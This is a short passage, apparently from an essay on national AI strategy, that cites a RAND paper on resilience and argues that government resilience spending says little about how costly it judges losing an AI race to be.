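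No government knows which side of that line it is on. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, Jackson (2026) also argues that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive AI strategy, and a large state can afford both resilience and racing. Much of the resilience work would be worthwhile even if the race didn't matter, since hospitals also need protection from criminals. A government's spending on resilience is therefore weak evidence of how costly it thinks losing would be.
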